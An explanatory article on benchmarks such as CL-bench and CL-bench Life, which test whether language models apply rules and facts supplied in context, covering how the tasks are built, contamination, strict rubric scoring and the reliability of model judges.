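# Benchmarks of how faithfully language models apply knowledge supplied in context

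## What do these benchmarks test?

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, draws on two sources of information when it answers a request. The first is what it learned in training, such as vocabulary, historical facts, the rules of chess, and the usual terms of a refund policy. Researchers call this parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The second is the context, which is everything a developer or user supplies with the request, including documents, rules, data, earlier turns of the conversation, and the standing instructions a developer places before the rest (the "system prompt").

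Most well-known AI tests, in mathematics or science for instance, lean on parametric knowledge. A newer group of benchmarks tests the use of context instead. Their makers assemble material that a model is unlikely to know from training, set tasks that depend on it, and check whether the model applies it correctly. The best-known example is CL-bench, which Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at the Chinese technology company Tencent and Fudan University, released in February. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists fictional legal systems, novel financial instruments and invented game rules among its materials. The best of ten leading models solved 23.7% of the tasks at release. (An unrelated benchmark, *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), which measures whether AI systems improve with experience over a series of tasks, also goes by the abbreviation CL-Bench.)

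Dou and colleagues test what they call context learning, which is acquiring new knowledge from the context and applying it to a task without any change to the model's weights. The tasks are meant to require new knowledge but only reasoning skills the model already has. For example, a model that reads the legal code of an invented country already knows how to argue from a statute, but has to learn that country's statutes. The low scores therefore surprised people, since leading models do very well on competition mathematics and expert-level exams. All ten models tested were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and those with an adjustable reasoning effort (a setting for how much the model thinks first) ran on high.

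Two other common terms in this literature are instruction-following and context learning. Instruction-following means meeting stated requirements on an answer, such as its format, its length, the order of its parts or what it must leave out. Tests of it usually put the requirement in the request itself, such as "write under 100 words" or "use no commas". Context learning often involves requirements that the request never mentions. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, give the example of a model that is asked only to watch a stream of computer events and log anomalies. A rule somewhere in a very long context requires the exact flag "Sequence_Gap_Warning" in the log when an event number is skipped. A model that reports the gap but leaves out the flag has failed.

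An answer is contextually faithful if it agrees with the supplied context, whether or not that context is true. For example, if a contract defines a month as 28 days, an answer that calculates a deadline using ordinary calendar months is unfaithful. Faithfulness is narrower than context learning, because an answer can agree with the documents in every sentence and still leave out a step the task needed.

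### In-context learning, retrieval and reading comprehension

The term "context learning" is easily confused with an older one, "in-context learning". With in-context learning, a user shows the model a few solved examples, such as three English words with their French translations, and then a fourth word without one. The model already knows French and uses the examples only to infer the format and behavior the user expects. A CL-bench task requires knowledge that the model lacks and has to learn from the context.

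This distinction is less sharp than it sounds. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *CLBench-V* that models can now take in hundreds or thousands of examples at once, and with that many, a model might well learn something it did not know. One of CL-bench's four categories also requires models to infer laws from experimental data, which is learning from examples in the ordinary sense. The distinction is clearest for rulebooks, manuals and statutes, which state the rule outright.

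Long-context retrieval is the ability to find a particular piece of information in a long text. In the classic "needle in a haystack" test, the tester plants one odd sentence in a mass of irrelevant text and asks the model for it. This tests a real weakness, since models can miss evidence in the middle of a long input, but the question points to the answer. In the event-log example, nothing in the user's request points to the flag, so a model that searched the context for whatever resembled the request could easily miss it. CL-bench inputs are also fairly short by current standards, averaging 10,400 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 8,000 English words, with a maximum of 65,000 tokens. Scores do fall as the inputs get longer, but length can't explain all of the difficulty.

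In reading comprehension, the answer is stated in the passage or follows from it in a step or two. One CL-bench context is the rulebook of an edition of the board game *Wingspan*. A comprehension question might be how a player gets eggs. The actual task gives the model a position with three cards in hand, three worms and no eggs, and asks it to play out the fewest turns that put all three cards on the table. The model has to combine the rules, track what each turn uses up, and follow a system prompt about how to present the answer.

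Wei and colleagues, whose benchmark extends the idea to charts, tables and maps, arrange these abilities in levels. At the bottom is grounding, which is finding and reading the evidence. Above it comes the application of new information. Their example is a company's return on equity, which the model must compute from a long financial report:

return on equity = net profit margin × asset turnover × equity multiplier

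The formula is standard and already in any current model's weights, so only the company's figures are new, whereas at the top level the rule itself is new. The scheme is useful because people often say that a model "can use documents" based on tasks from the lower two levels.

CL-bench deliberately does not test the ability to search for information. Many practical systems search a database or the web and then answer from what they found, and when such a system fails, it can be hard to tell whether it searched badly or misused good material. Dou and colleagues put everything the task needs into the context, so a bad search can't cause a failure.

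### A drone delivery

In one example task from Dou and colleagues' paper, the context is the technical manual for an invented drone fleet, the "SkyNet Logistics Drone Fleet SDK", version 4.5.2. The manual documents the functions, or commands, that a program can use to control the drones. It has a section on authentication and modules on navigation, payloads and safety. The safety module contains the function Safety_request_airspace(), which is mandatory for a legal flight.

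The system prompt makes the model an assistant to the fleet's operators. The model must turn their plain-language orders into strict pseudocode (a program in outline) and explain its reasons. It must refuse unsafe requests and offer a compliant alternative that uses only functions from the manual.

An operator now asks for drone D-998 to make an urgent delivery of Class-4 hazardous material to Sector 4 in gusting wind. The operator also tells the model to skip the safety checks by calling force_launch_override(), a function that isn't in the manual.

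So a good answer refuses the override and then lays out a flight that the operator could legally carry out, with the airspace request in its place and D-998 and Sector 4 filled in. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google reasoning model from late 2025, was run on high reasoning effort. It refused and correctly explained that the function was undocumented, but its alternative left out the airspace request and didn't specify which drone was to fly or where. It met two of the task's four rubrics, which are yes-or-no criteria, and got no credit because CL-bench counts a task as solved only when the answer meets every rubric.

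Dou and colleagues conclude that models can consult documentation for simple purposes, such as spotting a violation, but struggle to retrieve the relevant content when the task is complex. That seems only partly right. The model's explanation mentioned an error code, ERR-1002, which Dou and colleagues cite as a sign that it should have got the airspace request right. The drone's number and the destination were in the operator's message, where a model of this class would have no trouble finding them. It seems more likely that the model found the information but left it out of the program than that it failed to find it. This is a single case, which the benchmark's makers chose as an illustration.

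### Noticing, interpreting, carrying out

The drone task suggests that applying a rule from the context takes three steps. The model has to identify that the rule is relevant to the task, interpret it correctly, and carry it out in the answer. Gemini 3 Pro completed all three with the override. It identified that only documented functions were allowed, found that this one was not among them, and refused. With the airspace request, it seems to have failed at the last step.

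Noticing the relevant rule can be hard because it may have no words in common with the request. *RuleTrek* (2026), a benchmark of rule use in complicated scenarios, analyzes the rules that models failed to identify. Many were prerequisites, rules that have to apply before another rule can. In a tax scenario, missing a prerequisite made the later calculations wrong. Models also had to distinguish between rules that have similar descriptions but apply in different circumstances, and searching by similarity works worst for these rules.

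Models often misinterpret context because they fall back on what they learned in training. In shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, players can drop captured pieces back on the board, but a player may not drop a pawn into a column that already holds one of their own unpromoted pawns. *MMCL-Bench* (2026) includes a variant that allows two pawns in a column but not three. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 applied the standard rule to a drop that the variant allowed and declared it illegal. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict, because the context and the model's parametric knowledge give different answers.

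Models can also make mistakes when they have to combine rules. In another CL-bench task, a law student wants two schedules for the coming semester, one with the fewest credits allowed and one with the most. The course book sets a limit of 13 to 18 credits per semester and 29 to 32 per year, and the student has already taken 15 this year, so the most the student can take is 32 − 15 = 17. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, proposed 18. It got the minimum of 14 right, but the student had stated that number in the request. The model didn't subtract the 15 credits from the yearly maximum, though it had very likely read that maximum, which is in the same sentence of the course book as the semester limit.

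The clearest evidence about the last step comes from *ICLWorld* (November 2026), a benchmark for agents, which are models that operate a computer or a robot. Each agent receives a rule from the user, answers a question about it, and then attempts the task. The answers show whether agents that failed had understood the rule, and most had. In 53–69% of cases, agents identified the rule correctly and then did not carry it out. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, answered every question about the robot tasks correctly but succeeded in only 5.9% of the runs. Some of those failures must come from the difficulty of controlling a robot, so the figure overstates the difficulty of applying rules. Success after a wrong answer was rare, at 6% or less, so understanding the rule seems to be necessary, though it is far from sufficient.

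*ICLWorld* also gives each task in three versions, each with a different rule. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 48.6%, 48.6% and 75.7% of the computer tasks under the three rules, but only 37.8% under all three. Any stricter criterion would lower the score somewhat, but the gap between versions points to a weakness in tests with one rule per task. Some rules match what the agent would have done anyway, so success on those tasks is weak evidence that it followed the rule.

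Most benchmarks can't separate the steps this neatly, because the graders see only the finished answer. If a required line is missing, the model may have overlooked the rule, misread it, or understood it but failed to apply it. Dou and colleagues sort failures into ignored context, misused context and wrong format, and a single answer often falls into several of these categories.

### Systems that work from manuals and records

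Many business uses of language models depend on material that is absent from models' training data because it is private or too recent. Zhong and colleagues describe deployed systems in which the prompt "defines a novel operating environment", and they list product manuals, workflow policies, regulatory codes and software interface specifications. Supplying a company's documents in the context avoids the expense of training a model further on them, the risk of damaging its existing abilities, and the need to retrain it when the policy changes. This works only if the model uses the documents.

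Ordinary records are in some ways harder to use, because nobody wrote them to instruct anyone. *CL-bench Life* (2026) has 405 tasks built on messy everyday material, and these were also very difficult for the ten models it evaluated.

Such failures are a practical worry because they are easy to miss. Gemini 3 Pro refused the drone operator's dangerous request, gave a sensible reason and supplied a workflow, but the workflow left out airspace clearance. To notice the omission, the operator would have had to know the safety module, and people use an assistant like this partly so that they don't have to. An omission like this may matter little in a recipe or a study plan, but it makes a workflow for flying hazardous cargo useless.

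## How is a task made so that only the supplied context can solve it?

Domain experts wrote CL-bench by hand, starting with a context, then adding tasks, then rubrics. In one programming task, the context is the documentation of an invented language, EZLang, with its commands for storing a value, repeating a step or printing a result. A system prompt makes the model a coding coach for high-school students. A student asks for a program that checks the time every 30 minutes, prints it, stops at 5:30 p.m. and lists all the times it recorded. The task's six rubrics cover points such as correct EZLang syntax, the 30-minute interval and the stopping time.

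Dou and colleagues put the average effort at about 20 expert hours per context, including its tasks and rubrics. That comes to roughly 10,000 hours for the whole benchmark. A context has 3.8 tasks on average and at most 12. A task has 16.6 rubrics on average, though one has 114. The contexts fall into four categories:

| Category | Contexts | Tasks | Rubrics | Average input (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
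| Domain knowledge reasoning | 190 | 663 | 11,099 | 8,300 |
| Rule system application | 140 | 566 | 8,286 | 12,200 |
| Procedural task execution | 100 | 471 | 9,486 | 8,500 |
| Empirical discovery and simulation | 70 | 199 | 2,736 | 16,700 |
| Total | 500 | 1,899 | 31,607 | 10,400 |

Domain knowledge reasoning covers specialist material in fields such as law, finance and medicine. In one task, the model applies a fictional criminal code and must give its verdict before arguing from the code's sections. Rule system application covers games, mathematical systems, technical standards and programming languages, including EZLang.

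Procedural task execution covers manuals and workflows, such as the drone manual. Another example is a food brand's recipe assistant, whose instructions forbid dairy and peanuts, limit hands-on preparation to 15 minutes and require at least one of the brand's products. A user pastes in a recipe for oxtail macaroni and cheese and asks for a more sophisticated version. GPT-5.2 correctly refused to help with the dairy but did not provide a dairy-free recipe. The rules that matter are in the system prompt, and the pasted recipe is mostly a distraction.

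In empirical discovery and simulation, the model works from data or from a simulated environment. One user supplies a table of times and positions for an electron spiraling through a magnetic field and asks at what angle it entered. GPT-5.2 estimated the electron's speed across the field (4.54 million meters per second) and along it (8.91 million), and calculated

angle = arctan(4.54 / 8.91) = 27.0°

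The answer is right, but the response failed other rubrics because it didn't justify the assumed direction of the field or state the units. The electron task is in the category meant to make models infer laws from data, but it hardly requires that, since the formula is ordinary physics and only the data are new.

### Tasks in sequence

Just over half of the tasks (51.1%) come in sequences, in which later tasks depend on earlier ones. In one board-game context, the system prompt describes a conversation in which the user first pastes in the rules and gets a ten-point summary, then describes a situation in the game and gets two or three possible outcomes. Dou and colleagues write that later tasks rely on the "standard solutions" of earlier ones. This suggests that the model continues from a reference answer instead of its own earlier answer, which may contain mistakes. That would make the sequences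 easier than a real conversation.

Tasks that share a context are also not independent. A model that misreads a rulebook may fail every task that uses it, so the 1,899 tasks provide less statistical evidence than 1,899 independent tasks would. This matters most for the empirical category, where 199 tasks share only 70 contexts.

### Invented, altered and obscure material

A task can't show whether a model uses the supplied context if the model already knows the material. To prevent this, Dou and colleagues' experts could invent the material, alter something real, or choose something so obscure or recent that models were unlikely to have learned it. Dou and colleagues don't report how many contexts were made each way.

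Inventing the material gives the best protection against answers from memory, because no model can have trained on a legal code that didn't exist. But people build invented systems from familiar parts. The invented programming language EZLang has variables, lists and loops, which a model that knows Python already understands. Only the differences are new, such as EZLang's ban on "break" inside a "while" loop, which most languages allow. A long invented document may therefore contain only a few pages' worth of new knowledge. A fictional legal code is also more likely than a real one to have gaps and contradictions, because an expert with 20 hours can't test it the way courts test real law.

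Alteration means changing a historical event, a mathematical definition or a technical specification. It takes less work than inventing a whole system, and the result is more realistic. Everything the expert leaves unchanged is still familiar to the model, so a task tests new knowledge only if the answer depends on the altered part. The model then also has to set aside the version it learned in training. It may fail because the old version interferes, even if it would have learned the same rule easily in an unfamiliar field.

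Obscure and recent documents are the most realistic contexts, because real people wrote them for real purposes, but they are also the most likely to appear in a model's training data. One context is an opinion that a US appeals court issued on November 18, 2025, in a case about naturalization fraud. It was probably new to every model in the original evaluation, but court opinions are public, so the training data for a 2026 model may well include it, even if the benchmark had never been released.

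Obscurity is also hard to judge. One context is the first act of *Vortigern and Rowena*, a 1796 play that William Henry Ireland passed off as a lost work of Shakespeare. Few people have read it, but Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, recounted the history of the forgery without the script. The user mainly asked which characters speak in the act and which only appear. Answering that requires the script, but it is closer to reading comprehension than to learning something new. The *Wingspan* rulebook is for the game's third expansion, but the task about playing three birds uses only core actions that earlier editions already had.

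Some tasks have the opposite problem, because the context lacks information they need. One of the rubrics for the play requires its historical background, which isn't in the script. In another task, a user pastes in part of Ontario's regulation on elevators and asks which corporation it keeps mentioning, but the excerpt never names it. One rubric still requires the name, the Technical Standards and Safety Authority, while another requires the answer to acknowledge that the excerpt doesn't identify the corporation. GPT-5.1 failed the task even though it gave the right name and explained that the name came from its own knowledge. Dou and colleagues count this use of outside knowledge among its errors, although the system prompt allowed it as long as the model disclosed it.

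### Taking the context away

To check that the tasks depend on their contexts, Dou and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on 1,000 randomly chosen tasks with the contexts removed. It solved 0.9% of them. With the contexts, it had the top score of 23.7%. This rules out the simplest worry, that GPT-5.1 could solve a large share of the tasks from memory alone.

If models fail when the context is removed, that is evidence that the tasks depend on the context, but much weaker evidence that the context contains new knowledge. Many of the requests make no sense on their own. One user asks "What can be inferred from this dataset?" and another "What's the summary for this?" No model could answer these without the attachment, however well it knew the subject. Questions about "this chapter" of a famous novel would pass the same check. A better test would keep the document and remove only the rule that is supposed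 to be new.

The figure also depends on the scoring. A model fails a task if it misses one rubric, so a task that needs the context for a single rubric looks the same as one that needs it for all of them. In the *Wingspan* task, a model could meet three of the eleven rubrics without seeing the rulebook, because they concern the answer's length, tone and absence of lists.

A rough calculation shows how much room this leaves. Suppose that every task had the average 16.6 rubrics and that the model met each of them independently with probability *p*. Then

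solving rate = *p*^16.6

A solving rate of 0.9% corresponds to a *p* of about 0.75, and 23.7% to about 0.92. On these assumptions, GPT-5.1 could meet about three-quarters of the rubrics without any context. The real share is almost certainly lower, because failures come in clusters. For example, a model without the EZLang documentation will probably fail every rubric about syntax. Finding out how much lower would require the share of individual rubrics that GPT-5.1 met without the contexts, which Dou and colleagues don't report.

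Even when a task does need its context, a model can fail for reasons other than not learning that context. Gemini 3 Pro wrote valid EZLang for the student's clock program, so it had learned the language from the documentation. But the student had asked for a program that checked the time every 30 minutes and stopped at 5:30, and the model wrote one that checked every second and stopped after five checks, explaining that the class didn't have all day. The control can't distinguish failures like this from failures to learn.

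### What public release changes

Dou and colleagues have published all of CL-bench's data, so any model trained since February 2026 may have been trained on it. Training on the rubrics would do more damage than training on the contexts, because many rubrics contain the answer. For example, one rubric for the law student's schedule gives the figure of 17 credits and explains how to calculate it. Publication also removes the protection that invented material provided, because EZLang's documentation is now on the internet.

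Exposure to the benchmark probably had little effect on the original results. One of the ten models, HY 2.0, is Tencent's own, but Dou and colleagues note that the data were finalized only after Tencent had released that series. Newer models' scores are harder to interpret, because an improvement could come from better use of context, exposure to the benchmark, or both.

Repeating the no-context control on each new model would be an easy check, and a rising score would be a warning sign. A low score wouldn't rule out memorization, however, because a model that had partly memorized the rubrics could still fail nearly every task without the documents and score higher than it should with them.

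### Chats, notes and activity logs

*CL-bench Life*, also from Tencent and Fudan University, takes much of its new information from private life, such as strangers' group chats and bank statements, which a model is unlikely to have trained on. The annotators used private, public and newly written material, removed sensitive details, and spent about 13 hours on each context and its task. The benchmark has 405 tasks, each with its own context, and 5,348 rubrics. The contexts average 19,400 tokens, nearly twice the length of CL-bench's inputs, and the longest has 170,800.

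The tasks fall into three categories of 135 each. The first is communication, such as private chats, meetings and online forums. In one task, the members of a book club plan a "fancy" November dinner in a long group chat, changing the date and venue as they go. The model has to work out what they finally agreed and who organized it. The second is fragmentary notes and revisions. For example, the model has to turn a cyclist's trip plans, ride logs and repair notes into a checklist for a tour of several days. The third is records of behavior, such as game logs, browsing histories and fitness data. One user supplies workout logs from before and after an injury and asks which muscle groups were affected most.

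The new knowledge in *CL-bench Life* is mostly many small facts, some of them out of date, rather than unfamiliar rules or procedures. Following a book club's plans, for example, requires no new concept. The difficulty is deciding which facts still hold and how they fit together. *CL-bench Life* therefore complements CL-bench more than it repeats it, and a model could improve on one without improving on the other.

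About 59.8% of the tasks are multi-turn, but they differ from CL-bench's sequences. In these tasks, the earlier exchanges between the user and an assistant are part of the context, and only the last message sets the task.

In a no-context control, GPT-5.4 solved 1.7% of the tasks (seven), compared with 19.3% with the context. It probably didn't solve those seven from memory, because much of the material is private or newly written. Some tasks have only two rubrics, and a sensible generic answer could occasionally meet both. The control was also harsher than necessary because it removed the earlier conversation along with the records, leaving only the final question. Any question that referred back to earlier material would have become unintelligible.

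Outsiders can't fully check how the benchmark was built, because its makers give only a simplified account, citing "policy restrictions", and don't report how much of the material was already public.

### Maps, charts and financial reports

Writing tasks by hand is expensive, and both of these benchmarks contain only text. Wei and colleagues addressed both problems with CLBench-V, which has 3,443 tasks that combine text with images or material from illustrated documents. They took about three-quarters of the tasks from ten existing public benchmarks. These tasks include route planning on subway maps, questions about positions in sports scenes, and multiple-choice questions about scientific figures.

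Wei and colleagues converted all the questions to one format and used Qwen3.5-Plus, an Alibaba model, to screen them. It removed questions that a model could probably answer by a shortcut, such as finding a single line of text or ignoring the image. People then reviewed the rest. For questions originally meant to be answered by searching the web, Wei and colleagues moved the necessary evidence into the context. Qwen3.5-Plus was also one of the six models they evaluated, so the screening may have affected its score.

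They also built two new datasets with largely automated methods. One consists of 206 tasks that ask for a company's return on equity, nearly all with reports of more than 64,000 tokens. The other uses 581 recent medical papers, which Wei and colleagues chose to reduce the chance that models had already read them. The model receives a paper up to its results section and has to predict the findings. Its score for each paper is

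score = max(0, (correct findings − unsupported extra findings) / reference findings)

If a paper has eight reference findings and the model gets five right but adds two that the paper doesn't support, it scores (5 − 2) / 8 = 0.375. The subtraction penalizes a model for listing many guesses to include more of the right findings.

This dataset departs from CL-bench's principle that the context should contain everything the task needs. If the results are missing, the model has to predict them from the background and methods, and prior knowledge of the field will make its predictions more accurate. However, the prompt mentions result tables and figures, so some of the evidence may remain in the context.

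Wei and colleagues do not report running the models without the context. Such a test would be especially useful here because the converted benchmarks were already public and some questions are multiple choice. Random guessing gets a quarter of the four-option questions right on average.

InternVL3.5-30B-A3B, a small open-weight model, had the best overall score on CLBench-V at 0.2847, well ahead of GPT-5.4 at 0.1894. These scores aren't comparable to CL-bench's 23.7% because they average several kinds of grading. Every task counts equally, so large datasets dominate the average. About three-quarters of InternVL3.5-30B-A3B's total came from two datasets, the questions on scientific figures and the medical papers. CLBench-V also includes 96 tasks from CL-bench, with their tables turned into images. Qwen3.6-27B, which also served as the judge model, solved nine of these and GPT-5.4 solved one.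 The other four models, including InternVL3.5-30B-A3B, solved none.

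## How are answers graded, and how much does all-or-nothing scoring matter?

Answers to CL-bench tasks vary too much for a program to check them against a key. For example, two good flight plans for the same drone might have almost no lines in common. Dou and colleagues therefore had their experts write rubrics and used a language model, the judge model, to decide whether an answer meets each one. One rubric requires the answer to give the production budget of *Star Wars: The Force Awakens* as $447 million net or $533 million gross. Other rubrics cover calculations, judgments, procedure, completeness and format.

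GPT-5.1 is the judge for both CL-bench and *CL-bench Life*. Its prompt describes it as a "rigorous instruction-following grading teacher" and includes all of a task's rubrics at once. The judge lists the requirements, compares the answer with each, and checks its verdicts for omissions and leniency. It then outputs a yes or no for every rubric and an overall score of 1 or 0. The judge must also look for implicit requirements in the rubrics, such as style or logical structure, so it could fail an answer for something the expert never wrote down.

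The judge receives the rubrics and the answer, but not the context or the task. *CL-bench Life* reports that adding these made the judge worse at following its instructions, and warns that they could also make it more subjective. The rubrics therefore have to contain the facts. For example, one gives the gold total of each of ten players five minutes into a game. Without the context, the judge can't catch a false statement that no rubric covers or detect a mistake in a rubric.

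### The solving rate and the rubric pass rate

Suppose that task *i* has mᵢ rubrics, and let zᵢⱼ be 1 if the answer meets rubric *j* and 0 if it doesn't. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContextGuard*, write CL-bench's rule as a product:

sᵢ = zᵢ₁ × zᵢ₂ × zᵢ₃ × … (over all mᵢ rubrics)

A single 0 makes the whole product 0. The solving rate is the average of these scores over all N tasks, while the rubric pass rate pools the rubrics and ignores which task they belong to:

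solving rate = (Σᵢ sᵢ) / N

rubric pass rate = (Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢⱼ) / (Σᵢ mᵢ)

On a benchmark with only two tasks, a model might meet two of four rubrics on one, as Gemini 3 Pro did on the drone delivery task, and all 16 on the other. Its rubric pass rate would be 18/20 = 90%, but its solving rate would be 50%.

The gap between rubrics met and tasks solved is much larger on the real benchmark. When Zhong and colleagues reran CL-bench, GPT-5.1 on medium reasoning effort met 76.0% of the rubrics but solved 22.6% of the tasks. Gemini 3 Pro met 70.3% and solved 16.1%, and Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller Alibaba model, met 69.4% and solved 14.1%.

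### Near misses

A near miss is an answer that fails a task by only a few rubrics. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 missed exactly one rubric on 281 tasks, or 14.8% of the benchmark. Counting these tasks as solved would raise its score from 22.6% to about 37%.

To check that the one rubric had caused the failures, they deleted it from each of these tasks, then generated and graded new answers. After three runs, 99% of the tasks passed. That is surprisingly high, because a new answer could easily fail a different rubric. They don't say whether a task had to pass in every run or only one.

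Jin and colleagues counted how many rubrics Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model, missed on each task it failed. It missed at most three rubrics on 48.3% of those tasks and at most five on 72.6%. The table below also includes tasks for which the model produced no usable answer, which lowers the first figure to 47.2%. The last column shows what the solving rate would be if tasks with up to that many misses counted as solved.

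| Rubrics missed | Tasks | Share of tasks | Solving rate if tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 183 | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 1 | 243 | 12.8% | 22.4% |
| 2–3 | 567 | 29.9% | 52.3% |
| 4–8 | 700 | 36.9% | 89.2% |
| More than 8 | 206 | 10.8% | 100% |

Allowing one missed rubric per task would more than double the model's score, to about what GPT-5.1 gets under the strict rule. But an answer that misses only a few rubrics can still fail a large part of the task. The drone answer missed only two rubrics, which made up half of the task. Even on a task of average length, three missed rubrics are 18% of the requirements.

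*CL-bench Life* avoids this problem by recalculating the scores with a threshold set as a percentage of each task's rubrics instead of a number. GPT-5.4 solved about 77% of the tasks when an answer had to meet at least 60% of the rubrics, and 19% when it had to meet all of them. The scores of all ten models fell as the threshold rose, but their ranking stayed broadly the same.

### Repeated attempts

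The same team had five models attempt a random sample of 50 tasks many times. They report pass@k, the share of tasks a model solves at least once in *k* attempts, and pass^k, the share it solves in all *k*. Pass@k rose with more attempts, but the gains slowed substantially after eight. Pass^k fell steeply for every model, and GPT-5.4's had already dropped a lot by four attempts.

If GPT-5.4 had the same 19% chance of solving every task, it would solve 1 − 0.81^8 = 81% of them at least once in eight attempts. *CL-bench Life* concludes instead that extra attempts help only with a limited set of borderline tasks, and that most failures are on tasks too hard for current models. Success on the borderline tasks is partly luck, and some of that luck comes from the judge, which grades each new answer afresh. The sample is also small, since a model with a 19% solve rate solves only nine or ten of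 the 50 tasks in a typical run.

### Why the gap isn't even wider

If GPT-5.1 met each rubric independently with a probability of 76%, it would solve almost nothing. With the average of 16.6 rubrics per task,

0.76^16.6 = 0.011

or about 1% of tasks. Its original score of 23.7% would take about 92% per rubric. The real solving rate is some twenty times higher than independence predicts, for three reasons.

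Failures cluster because one mistake can make an answer fail several rubrics. Zhong and colleagues show an answer to a manufacturing task that met 10 of 19 rubrics. It added a separate step for positioning a spacer, which pushed every later step back by one. The rubrics required fastening the assembly as step 7, spinning it by hand as step 8 and checking the blueprint as step 10, so the added step put all three out of place. For the same total number of failures, this clustering leaves more answers with none.

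Tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose a model met every rubric on the easiest 20% of tasks and 70% of the rubrics on the rest. Its rubric pass rate would be 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%, the same as GPT-5.1's, and it would solve just over 20% of the tasks, nearly all of them from the easy group. Real tasks don't divide so neatly into two groups. In this example, only about 1.5% of tasks would fail by exactly one rubric, compared with the 14.8% that Zhong and colleagues found.

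The number of rubrics also varies, and tasks with fewer rubrics are much easier to solve. If half of the tasks had four rubrics and half had 29, the average would still be about 16.6. A model that met each rubric with a probability of 76% would solve 33% of the short tasks and almost none of the long ones, or 17% overall. The effect is probably weaker on CL-bench than in this example. GPT-5.1's average pass rate per task was 71.9%, lower than its pooled rate of 76.0%, so it tended to meet a larger share of the rubrics on tasks that had more of them.

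### How reliable is the judge?

Dou and colleagues regraded answers with two other judges, Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen 3 Max, and each agreed with GPT-5.1 more than 90% of the time. Because most answers fail, judges would often agree by chance. Two judges that each failed 83% of the answers at random would agree on 72% of them.

Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this. It measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance two judges achieve:

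κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. For *CL-bench Life*, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed 93.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.724. Those two figures imply a chance agreement of about 75.4%:

κ = (0.932 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754) = 0.72

The other two pairs, which included Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed 93.0% and 94.5% of the time, with kappas of 0.710 and 0.773. Kappas in this range are conventionally considered substantial agreement.

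The agreement figures imply that the two judges would agree about 75% of the time by chance. That would happen if each passed about 14% of the items, which is close to the ten models' average solving rate of 13.8%. The figures therefore probably describe verdicts on whole tasks. If so, the judges, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, disagreed on 6.8% of tasks when each passed only about 14%. If the disagreements were evenly split, each judge failed roughly a quarter of the answers that the other passed.

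Human annotators also reviewed 100 of the judge's grades for each benchmark and found more than 90% of them accurate. In CL-bench's check, the annotators could see GPT-5.1's reasons and scores, which may have swayed them. Zhong and colleagues ran a stricter test on 100 tasks where the judge had failed GPT-5.1's ordinary answer and passed one produced with their own method. Three annotators graded both answers without knowing the verdicts or which answer was which. By majority vote, they confirmed both verdicts in 92 cases. The result is good evidence that most of those improvements were real, but it doesn't cover tasks where the judge failed both answers.

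GPT-5.1 also graded its own answers, which could have biased the results in its favor. Dou and colleagues take the agreement between judges as a sign that it didn't noticeably inflate its own scores. But GPT-5.1 led Claude Opus 4.5 by only 2.6 percentage points, and the judges could easily reach 90% agreement despite a bias of that size. Comparing the rankings that each judge produces would be a more direct test.

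### How small errors add up

All-or-nothing scoring magnifies some of the judge's mistakes. Suppose that the judge wrongly fails 2% of the rubrics that an answer meets, at random. A perfect answer to a task with 16.6 rubrics then passes with a probability of

0.98^16.6 = 0.715

so a flawless model would lose about 28% of its tasks. On the task with 114 rubrics, a perfect answer would pass only 10% of the time.

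Judge errors in the model's favor matter less, because wrongly passing a rubric changes a failing grade to a pass only if the answer met all the other rubrics. If the judge wrongly passed 2% of the rubrics that answers failed, only about six of the 281 GPT-5.1 answers that missed a single rubric would pass. Random judge error therefore probably makes models look worse than they are, but it is unlikely to explain most of the failures, because correcting for a 2% error rate would raise GPT-5.1's score only from 23.7% to about 33%.

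The rate at which the judge wrongly fails rubrics is unknown. Dou and colleagues don't say whether their 90% figure refers to rubrics or whole answers, which makes a large difference. If the judge wrongly failed 10% of rubrics at random, a perfect answer would pass only 17% of the time, less often than GPT-5.1's answers did.

### Judging one rubric at a time

A judge that checks dozens of rubrics in one pass may miss some, or its verdict on one may influence the next. Jin and colleagues therefore had their judge, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, grade each rubric separately three times, and they used the majority verdict. Grading all of CL-bench this way takes 94,821 calls to the judge, compared with 1,899 when rubrics are judged together.

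Any two votes on the same rubric agreed 88.3% of the time, so the three votes split two to one on about 17.6% of rubrics. Agreement on whole tasks was higher, at 93.5%, because most failed answers miss several rubrics, and changing one verdict usually doesn't change the task's result.

Majority voting could make grading much more accurate. If every vote had the same independent chance of being wrong, the frequency of split votes would imply an error rate of about 6.3% per vote, which the majority would reduce to 1.1%. A perfect answer to an average task would then pass 83% of the time, compared with 34% if a single vote decided each rubric. The real benefit is probably smaller, because mistakes are likely to concentrate on ambiguous rubrics, where the same model may be wrong all three times.

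In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, the judge seems to have wrongly failed a draft by Qwen3.5-4B on one rubric. In this flood-response task, the system prompt forbids all infrastructure commands, such as starting pumps, while the power grid is overloaded. The grid was overloaded, and the draft correctly issued no such command. The rubric was about issuing infrastructure commands that were necessary and permissible, but none was permissible. The judge wasn't shown the context containing the rule, and taking three votes didn't help.

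Jin and colleagues write that their method was substantially more consistent than joint judging, but they give no figure for joint judging. They also report over 90% agreement with the original GPT-5.1 judge on a sample of tasks. If that figure is for whole tasks, it is weak evidence, because Qwen3.5-4B solved only 9.6% of them and a judge that failed every answer would agree about as often. *CL-bench Life* reports noticeable bias in smaller and open-source judges. Scores from the two grading methods are therefore not directly comparable, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge.

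### Is strict scoring fair?

The best argument for strict scoring is that some tasks are only useful when complete. For example, a flight without airspace clearance is illegal even if the rest of the flight plan is correct. Partial credit is also a weak measure of whether a user can rely on an answer. If an answer meets 76% of its requirements and the user doesn't know which ones, the user still has to check everything.

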